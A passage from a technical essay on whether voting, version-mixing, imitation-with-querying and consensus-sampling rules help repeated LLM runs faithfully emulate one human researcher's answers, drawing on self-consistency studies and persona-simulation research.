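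Suppose runs match the original researcher 90% of the time on four fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest. The harder questions might be ones where the runs have to infer the researcher's view from an old paper on another subject. On any single question, the runs are independent, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. A single run then matches the researcher on $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3 = 78\%$ of questions.

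Across questions, however, the errors are correlated. A run misses 22% of the time overall, but if one run has missed, the question is probably from the misleading group, and a second run on the same question misses 48% of the time. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, gives the correlation as the variance of the match rate across questions, divided by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average match rate. Here that is 0.0576/0.1716, or about 0.34.

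| Runs in the vote | Questions on which the vote matches the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 82.6% |
| 11 | 81.5% |
| 25 | 80.3% |
| Unlimited | 80.0% |

Unlimited voting gets every question in the first group right and every question in the second group wrong, for a match rate of 80%. The match rate peaks at a smaller number of votes because a few votes fix most errors on the easy questions, while accuracy on the misleading questions falls to zero more slowly. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) provides a formula for the best number of votes in a mixture like this, which is about five here.

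Voting over unlimited runs raises the overall score by two points, but it never gives the original's answer on the misleading questions, where a single run does so 30% of the time. If those are the questions on which the original differs from other experts, voting removes what made the original worth consulting.

The effective number of votes does not reveal this. With a correlation of 0.34, it cannot exceed about three, and the normal approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* would then predict a match rate of 88%, compared with the true 80%. If runs instead matched the original 95% of the time on half the questions and 55% of the time on the others, the correlation would be 0.21 and the effective number could not exceed 4.7. Unlimited voting would still match the original on every question, because the runs' match rate is above one half on each. Aksu proves that,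 in general, a shared cause leaves a permanent error only if it can push voters' accuracy below one half.

A laboratory can also easily measure the wrong correlation. Nitarach estimated $\rho$ separately for each competition problem, found that all 19 values were negative, and concluded that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated. But the formula compares pairs of attempts with the average of those same attempts, so it always returns $-1/(N-1)$ for $N$ attempts, whatever the votes were. It also has to exclude problems that every attempt got right or every attempt got wrong, which are the clearest evidence of shared success and shared error. A laboratory has to compare runs across many questions to detect the correlation that matters.

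### When more runs help

| | Average of numbers | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| More runs help | The runs differ, and $s^2/n$ is still sizeable compared with $b^2$ | The original's answer is more probable than any other |
| More runs do nothing | The runs all give the same number | The runs all give the same answer, or two options are exactly tied |
| More runs make matters worse | Each run becomes less faithful | Another answer is more probable, or each run becomes less faithful |

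Runs can become less faithful if they share a fixed budget. In Nitarach's competition entry, which was scored on mathematical accuracy, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 lowered a smaller model's score from 31 to 26 out of 50. Each attempt had less time, and the success rate per attempt fell from 61% to 52%. Shorter runs of an emulated researcher would also have less time to think, though they would have less time to drift.

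For a whole set of questions, the Stanford entry gives a condition under which larger votes never do worse. For every distance from one half, at least as many questions must have a match rate that far above one half as that far below it. The mixture fails because it has questions at 30% and none at 70%. It would pass if the misleading questions were at 10%, because far more questions are at 90%, which is equally far above one half. The overall match rate would then start lower, at 74%, and rise steadily to 80%.

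Liu offers a less demanding check for yes-or-no questions. To adapt it, a laboratory could have the original answer a set of questions and then run the emulation twice on each. If pairs of runs in which exactly one matches the original's answer are more than twice as common as pairs in which neither does, a majority vote of three runs is sure to beat a single run on average. The mixture narrowly meets this condition, with 22.8% against 10.6%. But Liu's bounds would still allow unlimited voting to match the original on anywhere from 58% to 100% of questions, because two runs per question cannot show how often the emulation's chance of matching is just above or just below one half. Twenty runs per question would estimate this much better and take no more of the original's time.

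## What repeated voting does to language-model answers

A large vote returns the answer the model gives most often, so its value depends on how often that answer is right. Researchers have tested this on mathematics and science problems with known solutions. These tests measure correctness, so their results apply only by analogy to how faithfully a model emulates a person.

### How self-consistency works

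*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method, *self-consistency*, as an alternative to taking a model's single answer.

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Set the temperature above zero, since the chains would otherwise be nearly identical. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
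3. Generate *m* chains of reasoning separately. They used 40.
4. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each chain. For arithmetic, their program took the first number after the words "The answer is".
5. Count identical answers and return the most frequent one, $\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$.
6. If two answers tie, apply a rule chosen in advance.

Voting over repeated runs can produce a different answer from a single run at temperature zero. At temperature zero, the model takes the most probable word at each step, which gives one chain of reasoning. A vote adds up all the sampled chains that reach the same answer, so an answer reached by many different chains can win even if none of them is the temperature-zero chain.

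Ties are common enough to matter. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that 7.5% of votes on competition mathematics, each using 50 samples from GPT-4.1 models, ended in a tie. Some studies break ties alphabetically, which would always favour "no" on a yes-or-no question.

Extracting only the final answers also discards the reasoning. One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the US. Two chains correctly answer no, but one uses slightly wrong population figures. Counting both equally is harmless in a quiz, but an emulated researcher might doubt the oversight method in one run because it distrusts planted mistakes, and in another because it misread the track record. The vote would still count both runs equally as "no".

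### The gains of 2022

Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because a problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong ones. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. At temperature zero, the model left out the second stop and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways.

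On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Gains on commonsense questions were smaller, at 3.5 points on one set of science questions and 6.3 on a set that needs several steps of inference. Five or ten samples produced most of the improvement.

Newer models gain less from voting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) tested four reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on a set of competition problems called MATH-500. The models were already right about 95% of the time, and a vote among eight answers added 1.1 percentage points.

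### Hard science questions

Voting works less well when the model's most common answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (August 2026) ran two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model answered every question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna then compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

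| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Overall accuracy, 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but slightly raised the average, because the average gain was larger than the average loss. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, voting over a very large number of samples raises accuracy by $1-p$ when that answer is the most likely one and lowers it by $p$ when it is not. On a hard question $p$ is often small, so the possible loss is small too. A question that the model gets right in 3 samples out of 64 counts as a backfire, but voting lowers accuracy on it by less than five points. The 56.6% is therefore a count of questions and a poor measure of the amount of harm.

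The extreme cases show that the effect of voting depends heavily on how the wrong answers are spread. Qwen's worst question lost 47 points, so the right answer must have come up in nearly half the samples and still lost to one wrong answer. Its best question gained 66 points, so the right answer won with at most about a third of the samples, because the wrong answers were split. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) also argues that voting amplifies errors when the correct solutions are in a minority.

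Bahuguna fixed the predictions in advance for 151 of the questions, and the backfire rates on those were similar, at 60.3% and 65.6%. The Llama result is weak evidence because the model's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Both models are also small and dated by current standards, and neither is a reasoning model.

Voting can also be less accurate than the temperature-zero answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested even smaller models on mathematics and found that voting turned a correct temperature-zero answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts. In one setting, these errors outnumbered the answers that voting corrected, so voting scored three points lower.

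### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

When 30 out of 32 samples give the same wrong answer, the samples may not be independent. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of this agreement independent sampling fails to explain. They took batches of votes in which the winner was wrong and measured the winner's average share. For each question, they then estimated from the other batches how often the model gives each answer, and simulated new batches by drawing votes independently at those rates. They kept the simulated batches with a wrong winner and compared the winner's share with that in the real batches.

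The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement among samples from five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, an American math competition with whole-number answers. The samples behaved like independent draws from a lopsided distribution. Copies with no access to each other's work can therefore agree on a mistake because the model tends to give the same wrong answer to that question.

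For GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59–78% on AIME. Students in a graduate class wrote their own prompts for those batches, so differences between prompts may explain part of the rest of the agreement. A second simulation, which let the model's preferences vary from batch to batch, more than accounted for the rest on AIME. The method cannot show why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

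### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Emulated researchers would probably run on reasoning models, which differ from other models in training as well as in how they answer. Althoubi avoided this confound by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning chain from the same weights. The experiment tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, plus four other models. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for 74,944 samples in total.

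The main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, this is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model gets six of eight samples wrong. If four of the six wrong answers agree and the other two differ from those four and from each other, $C$ is 12/30, or 0.40. If all six agree, $C$ is 1.

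Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), typically by about 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. The rise also appeared in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to problems the model got wrong both with and without reasoning. It therefore does not seem to occur only because a reasoning model makes fewer mistakes and those that remain are on problems with one tempting wrong answer.

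On MATH-500, a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models gained fewer points, 1.1 against 3.5, because they had fewer errors to correct. With reasoning on, the share of problems that Qwen3 got right in fewer than half its samples fell from 37% to 14% on average. Those are mostly the problems where a vote can go wrong, so reasoning left fewer problems on which similar errors could lead to a wrong answer.

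Within that smaller set, voting produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$).

Althoubi also attributes Bahuguna's failures to the concentration of errors. That can be only part of the explanation, since Bahuguna's two models had no reasoning mode and still agreed on wrong answers.

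### Giving confident samples more weight

A *confidence-weighted* vote adds up the model's confidence scores instead of counting answers, so a correct minority could win if the model is more confident in it. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2022, weighting each chain by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with this method and 74.4% with a plain count. The weighting made little difference because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its chains.

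Althoubi tested seven newer weighting methods with eight models on five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. The weights came from signals such as word probabilities, the length of the reasoning and the amount of hedging. After correction for the number of tests, weighting did not reliably beat a plain vote in any combination. Before correction, it did in five, fewer than the about 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5% of cases, so weighting could have improved few answers.

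Bahuguna's measurements suggest why. When a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically still gave its answer odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option when writing it, apparently because the preceding reasoning had already determined the answer. Across different questions, correct samples had slightly higher confidence than incorrect ones. But Bahuguna found no such difference among samples for the *same* question, which is the comparison a weighted vote needs.

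In the oversight example, a laboratory therefore probably couldn't make the three runs that kept the original's doubt outweigh the seven that lost it by asking the model how sure it was, because those seven would probably be just as sure. Weighting also cannot recover an answer that no run gave. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports this limit for methods that pick among existing samples, and finds that methods that produce new answers can correct some wrong votes but also overturn some right ones.

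### Agreement as a warning signal

Wang and colleagues noticed that the share of samples behind the winning answer correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and proposed it as a measure of the model's uncertainty. This would be convenient for an emulation, because measuring agreement requires no extra runs and none of the original researcher's time.

Agreement between samples is a much weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples per vote. Zhang and colleagues took their GPT-4.1 batches from this collection. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The largest model reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA votes. Of those confident votes, 48% were wrong, compared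 with 52% of all its votes, so high agreement gave the user almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

Some of that agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions tested. In a smaller check on newer models, when at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model whose samples agreed less often. These numbers are rough because the check on newer models used 48 questions with ten samples each, the class's GPT-4.1 runs did not record exact model versions, and some GPQA answers may be mislabelled.

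Bahuguna's results look similar. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% at lower agreement. Llama's winning answers were right 28.6% of the time at the highest agreement and slightly more often at the lowest.

Althoubi's figures are far more favourable. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen incorrect one 92–96% of the time for the two Qwen3 models. The difference in problems probably explains most of this. MATH-500 includes many problems that the models always get right, and agreement easily separates those from the few they find hard. On GPQA Diamond, the same measure was only 60.5% for Gemma-3-12B, although Althoubi calculates that even an ideal signal would have reached only 73.5% because some correct answers were lucky guesses. Agreement seems good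 at telling easy questions from hard ones but poor at telling right answers from wrong ones among the hard questions, which are mostly what a laboratory would ask an emulated researcher.

A large majority also doesn't guarantee the same winner next time. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of batches of GPT-4.1-mini answers to the same GPQA question, and the winner changed in 40% of pairs. Even at 98% agreement or more, it changed in 17%. These batches also came from people with different prompts, so a fixed prompt would probably give steadier results, but the changes suggest that near-unanimity can depend on the prompt's wording.

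Stopping a vote once the runs reach a consensus reliably saves money. When Ding simulated this, the votes took 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. The saving depends only on early agreement predicting the result of the full vote.

Wide disagreement among runs of an emulated researcher is still a good reason to ask the original researcher, because at least some of the runs must be unfaithful unless the original is equally undecided. However, near-unanimity among the runs is not a reason to skip asking.

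### What carries over to an emulated researcher

Voting works best when an emulation loses the original's view only through occasional slips, such as a misread question, a forgotten step like the cyclist's second stop, or a lapse into the assistant's voice. If one run in five slips, a vote of 11 runs returns a wrong answer only about 1% of the time, even if every slip gives the same wrong answer. The risk that voting makes answers worse is very small. In Althoubi's experiment, the vote was wrong at most 0.2% of the time on problems that the model mostly got right.

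Voting may also make up for some carelessness in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues scrambled the numbers in the worked examples they gave the model LaMDA, its temperature-zero accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. Voting raised it to 23.4%, but the scrambled numbers still lowered accuracy, since voting with correct examples reached 27.7%.

In the unfavourable case, the persona material moves only a minority of runs away from the default persona's answer. Voting would then favour the default answer, and the combined answer would be *less* likely than a single run's to match the original researcher's. This is an inference from experiments that scored answers for truth and did not involve emulating a persona.

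The closest evidence comes from *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), which simulated groups of people answering surveys and found that voting over single-choice answers matched real responses worse than asking the model for a whole distribution. Its working hypothesis is that voting exaggerates the dominant opinion and suppresses minority ones. The personas in that test consisted of a single attribute, such as gender, which gave the model little reason to vary its answers. Voting destroys a group's spread of opinions, but one researcher may well have a single answer, in which case it is fine for voting to concentrate on one answer as long as it is the researcher's own.

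*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) argues that a model given a demographic persona tends to produce the most stereotypical view of that group. If a model treats "alignment researcher with a background in statistics" the same way, its most frequent answer will be the typical one for such people. However, a researcher's collected papers contain much more information than a demographic label, and might prevent this.

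People already vote over persona runs. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gave a security survey to models playing six expert personas, ran each persona ten times and kept the most frequent answer to each categorical question. For questions that allowed several answers, one of its alternative rules kept an option only if it appeared in at least half the runs. That rule would drop a concern that appeared in four of the ten runs from that expert's answer.

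Althoubi's result on reasoning is harder to apply to an emulated researcher. In that experiment, reasoning made errors more alike but also rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Errors became rarer because reasoning helps a model find the truth, but it is less clear that reasoning helps a model predict what a particular person would say. More reasoning might lead runs to the old paper on planted mistakes, or it might lead them more consistently to the standard argument from the track record. In the second case, the emulation's errors would become more alike without becoming rarer.

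An experiment could test the main inference directly. The original researcher would privately answer a set of new questions, and the same model would answer them without a persona. The experimenters would pick some questions where the two answers differ and some where they agree. They would then run the emulation 64 times per question and compute the vote for random subsets of 1, 5, 11 and 25 runs, much as Bahuguna did.

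If the default persona supplies the most likely answer, votes over more runs should match the no-persona model more often and the original less often on the first group of questions. If the persona material is strong enough, the opposite should happen. An average over all the questions could hide both patterns, so questions where voting gained the original's answer should be counted separately from those where voting lost it. The second group of questions would show how well voting removes ordinary slips. Repeating the measurement at the end of a long task would show whether drift can make voting fail on questions it previously got right.

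## Making the runs less alike

Repeated runs of one emulation show how much its answers vary by chance, but they do not reveal mistakes that come from the model, the prompt or the documents, because every run shares those mistakes. A laboratory has to change the emulation itself to make them differ between runs.

Call each combination of model, prompt and documents a *version*. Run $i$ of version $j$ answers

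$$A_{ij} = \theta + b + c_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\theta$ is the original's answer and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise with standard deviation $s$, as before. The shared error now has two parts: $b$, which all versions have in common, and $c_j$, which belongs to one version and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\tau$. If the errors are independent, averaging $r$ runs from each of $m$ versions gives a mean squared error of

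$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{s^2}{mr}$$

In the oversight forecast, suppose $b$ is 0.06, $\tau$ is 0.08 and $s$ is 0.10. Ten runs of one version have a root-mean-square error of 0.105, and one run from each of ten versions reduces this to 0.072. But the extra versions may be worse than the one the laboratory would have chosen. If they raise $b$ to 0.10, the error is 0.108, slightly higher than with ten runs of one version.

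### Temperature

Raising the sampling temperature mainly changes the noise. Every run still gets the same prompt and papers, so the change has little effect on $b$ or $c_j$. A high enough temperature also makes each run worse.

*Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) tried temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on 120 simulated people. Even the noise hardly changed, and the fidelity scores mostly held up. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulated participants in operations-management experiments. Higher temperatures made their behavior more varied but often caused hallucinations. The extra variety sometimes brought the simulation closer to the published results because real participants differ from one another, but an emulation of one researcher doesn't need to reproduce differences between people.

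### Rewording the prompt and assigning strategies

Rewording the persona prompt between runs can keep them from sharing errors that depend on phrasing. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested three wordings of one demographic persona, all containing the same information. The score for agreement with human results varied by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points among the wordings, depending on the model and the study being simulated. A laboratory that uses a single prompt could therefore miss a sizeable error. Rewording should reduce fidelity only slightly, as long as the content stays the same.

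Prompting runs to reason in different ways is a bigger change. Nitarach tested this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, by taking a vote among eight attempts by one model at each problem. With the same prompt for all eight, the entry solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 submissions, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then gave some attempts prompts to start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem before solving it. Changing the prompts for three, five and six of the eight attempts gave scores of 40, 40 and 38.

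The experiment shows no clear gain or loss from mixing strategies, because each mix had only one submission and all three scores are within one standard deviation of the baseline. Nitarach nevertheless concludes that more diversity means worse performance. The alternative strategies seem to have been weaker. When all eight attempts used the same alternative strategy, the scores were 37, 39 and 36. At a temperature of 0.5, where attempts should vary less by chance and assigned strategies should therefore help most, an equal mix scored 36, compared with 38 without it.

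Varied prompts worked better for Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, who asked models to judge whether proofs were correct. Their ensemble makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. It raised the accuracy of smaller models by up to 9.1%. However, an automated search had refined the prompts and the threshold on 200 proofs with known grades, and Naik and colleagues then chose the best configuration on 400 more. To tune persona prompts in the same way, a laboratory would need the original's answers to hundreds of questions. Without them, it cannot tell a prompt that brings out the original's doubts from one that makes the model doubt everything. (The strictest error-finding prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.)

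Assigning a strategy can also make a run less like the original researcher, which a mathematics score cannot measure. For example, if the original never works backwards, a run that does so is less like the original, even when it reaches a better answer.

### Resampling the source texts

A laboratory could instead give each run a different part of the original's writings. This would help when one document has too much influence, such as an early manifesto that the search software retrieves for every question.

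Giving each run a random subset of the original's essays risks losing unusual views. Suppose the original has written forty essays, only one of which explains the distrust of planted mistakes, and each run gets a random twenty. About half the runs won't have that essay. The others may still miss it, because the search doesn't return it or the model gives it little weight. If a run that has the essay uses it with probability $u$, the distrust appears in a run with probability $u/2$. This is at most one half, so even if the model used the essay every time it had it, the distrust wouldn't reliably appear in a majority of runs.

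Suppose that 60% of runs make the connection when each run has all forty essays. A vote of 11 runs then returns the original's "no" 75% of the time. If each run has only twenty essays, half the runs have the right essay. Perhaps 80% of those use it, because there is less competing material, but that is only 40% of all runs, and the vote returns "no" 25% of the time.

A view that appears in several essays is much safer:

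| Essays containing the view, out of 40 | Runs that get at least one of them | How often those runs must use it to form a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Impossible |
| 2 | 76% | More than 66% |
| 3 | 88% | More than 57% |
| 5 | 98% | More than 51% |

Giving each run 36 essays lowers the requirement for a view found in one essay to 56%, but the runs then have almost the same material, so they will probably make almost the same mistakes.

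The vote removes anything that depends on few documents, including an opinion the original researcher has since abandoned or a joke that the model takes literally. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that deliberately uses this effect, which Vyas and colleagues designed for copyright protection. The method trains models on separate parts of the data and samples only where they agree, which limits how much any output can depend on one protected text. The same limit applies to an idiosyncrasy found in only one essay.

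Resampling seems more useful for finding which documents matter. If 16 of the 20 runs with a certain essay answer "no", and none of the 20 without it do, the laboratory has found the source of the disagreement and can ask the original whether the essay applies. This only works if the model actually uses the material. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a large study in which digital twins scored 0.748 for accuracy with a full profile and 0.746 with only demographics. A model that gains so little from the extra material may not change its answer when some of it is missing.

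### Mixing base models

Using different base models could keep the runs from all sharing errors that come from one developer's training. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from many developers, all at temperature zero. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

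Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' claim that it does not help is true only by comparison with the best models. The average model scored about 75%, and someone who could not tell which models were good would have gained a lot from voting. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. That figure overstates what a better rule for combining answers could recover, because with 15 models and four options, some of the right answers will be lucky guesses.

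A laboratory emulating a researcher is in a similar position, because it needs the original researcher's answers to find out which base model is most faithful. Mixing base models protects it from choosing a bad one. If it has already tested the models against the original, adding less faithful ones may only make the combined answer worse than the best model's.

The variety is also smaller than the number of developers suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some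 of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found more encouraging correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' successes on calculation problems, which leaves some room for them to correct each other.

A laboratory should therefore choose models by how much their errors differ. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checking model from another family shared no fewer errors with the first judge than one from the same family. The gains were largest, at 10.0 points, where the errors were least alike, though this result comes from only six configurations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) trained the same model twice with different random seeds, and adding the second judge was worth only 0.11 of an independent vote. A second fine-tuned copy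 of an emulation might add just as little.

Averaging over models can also remove what distinguishes one person from another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a workplace survey as particular Lithuanian employees. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data. The average of all 37 scored 0.56, lower than any single model, probably because averaging kept the errors the models shared but removed much of the variation between employees. The score partly measures that variation, so the low result does not show that each person's answers became less accurate. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that averaging models improved predictions of how many real students would get a question right, but those predictions are about a group, where individual differences are supposed to average out.

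### Using disagreement to decide when to ask

The versions might be more useful if a minority could block an answer instead of being outvoted. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such a rule. Its imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and weights each model by how well it has predicted that person's past choices.

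1. Rank the candidates by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of itself and all the candidates above it.
2. For each possible action, find the *lowest* probability that any remaining candidate gives it.
3. Take each action with that probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose, and update the weights.

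Suppose three equally plausible versions of the emulated researcher answer "yes, the oversight method will work" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The lowest probability that any version gives is 0.1 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", so the imitator gives each answer 10% of the time and asks the original researcher the remaining 80%. A vote among many runs would almost always return "yes".

The rule has a proof behind it. Let $q_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions, and $w$ the weight that the true model of the demonstrator has at the start. Then

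$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} q_t^3\Bigr] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Since the sum is finite, the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model is never dropped, and then the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's. If neither the demonstrator nor the surroundings react to whether the demonstrator or the imitator made a choice, events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator.

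In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to a travel agent's three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million candidate models. Each trial ran for 32,768 steps, roughly three eighths of which involved a client's request. Over 20 trials, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per trial, and no client left. The theoretical limit is far looser, since the right side of the inequality is about $2\times10^{50}$ with equal starting weights.

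The crucial assumption is that the true demonstrator is on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model will always differ somewhat from the person, and they cannot say in general how to choose $\alpha$, which should be far below the unknown $w$. Using different prompts, documents and base models comes closer to providing separate theories of the original than repeating one emulation ten times. But if all the resulting emulations have lost the doubt about planted mistakes, they will agree on "yes" and the imitator will hardly ever ask the demonstrator.

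### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues instead aim to limit the harm from a few unsafe models without knowing which ones they are. Their rule takes $k$ models, and they assume that at least $s$ of them are safe.

1. Pick a model at random and generate an output from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.
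4. If it is rejected, try again, up to $R$ times. After that, abstain.

Applied to the same three versions, with $s=2$, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | "Yes" | "No" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version at random | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Vote over very many runs | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Online imitation | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Consensus sampling, one try | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Consensus sampling, three tries | 70% | 23% | 6% |

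With $s=1$ and a single try, consensus sampling gives the same figures as the imitation rule. With $s=2$, it protects against a single version that differs from the rest, which here is the one that kept the original's doubt. "No" makes up only 25% of the answers it does return, compared with 40% for picking a version at random. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and accept it because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one.

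They prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models, however one defines "unsafe". This guarantee is valuable for rare events such as a planted software vulnerability. In an experiment with three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture, the rule returned none of the doctored images in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials when allowed one try and in none when allowed four. But if "unsafe" means "an answer the original would reject", the two safest versions in the table have an average risk of 45%, and with three tries the limit is above 100%. The guarantee is also not useful when every version shares the error.

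The rule also needs the models to overlap, that is, to give substantial probability to the same outputs. This is realistic for a yes-or-no verdict, but two models will almost never give similar probabilities to the same long memo, even when both are faithful. The rule would therefore nearly always abstain on long memos. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reduces abstention by flipping a coin after the last failed try and sometimes returning one of the rejected outputs. For an emulated researcher, this would lose useful information, because a laboratory that gets no answer knows to ask the original researcher.

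## Merging or choosing among long written answers

Most research outputs are memos, plans or arguments of several pages, and no two runs write the same one. Counting only their verdicts would discard the reasoning, which is most of what a laboratory wants from the original researcher. To keep the reasoning, the laboratory has to choose one of the outputs or have a new one written from them.

Suppose each of the ten runs in the oversight example writes a memo. Seven conclude "yes" based on the track record, and three conclude "no" based on the weakness of planted mistakes, as the original researcher would.

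### The memo most like the others

The *medoid* of a set of texts is the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. A laboratory can find it in four steps:

1. Pick a measure $u(y, y')$ of how similar two texts are. It might count shared words, compare *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or use a judge model's rating of how well two texts agree.
2. Apply the measure to every pair. Ten memos make 45 pairs.
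3. Average each memo's similarity to the other nine.
4. Return the memo with the highest average, unchanged:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

This is a version of *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a method common in machine translation, which picks the output with the highest expected similarity to the others the model might have written. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) explains that the ordinary vote is a special case in which the similarity $u$ is 1 if two outputs have the same final answer and 0 otherwise.

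Suppose two memos have a similarity of 0.8 if they make the same argument and 0.4 if they make different ones. A standard memo's average similarity to the other nine is then (6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4)/9 = 0.67, and a planted-mistakes memo's is (2 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.4)/9 = 0.49. The medoid is therefore a standard memo, just as the vote would be "yes".

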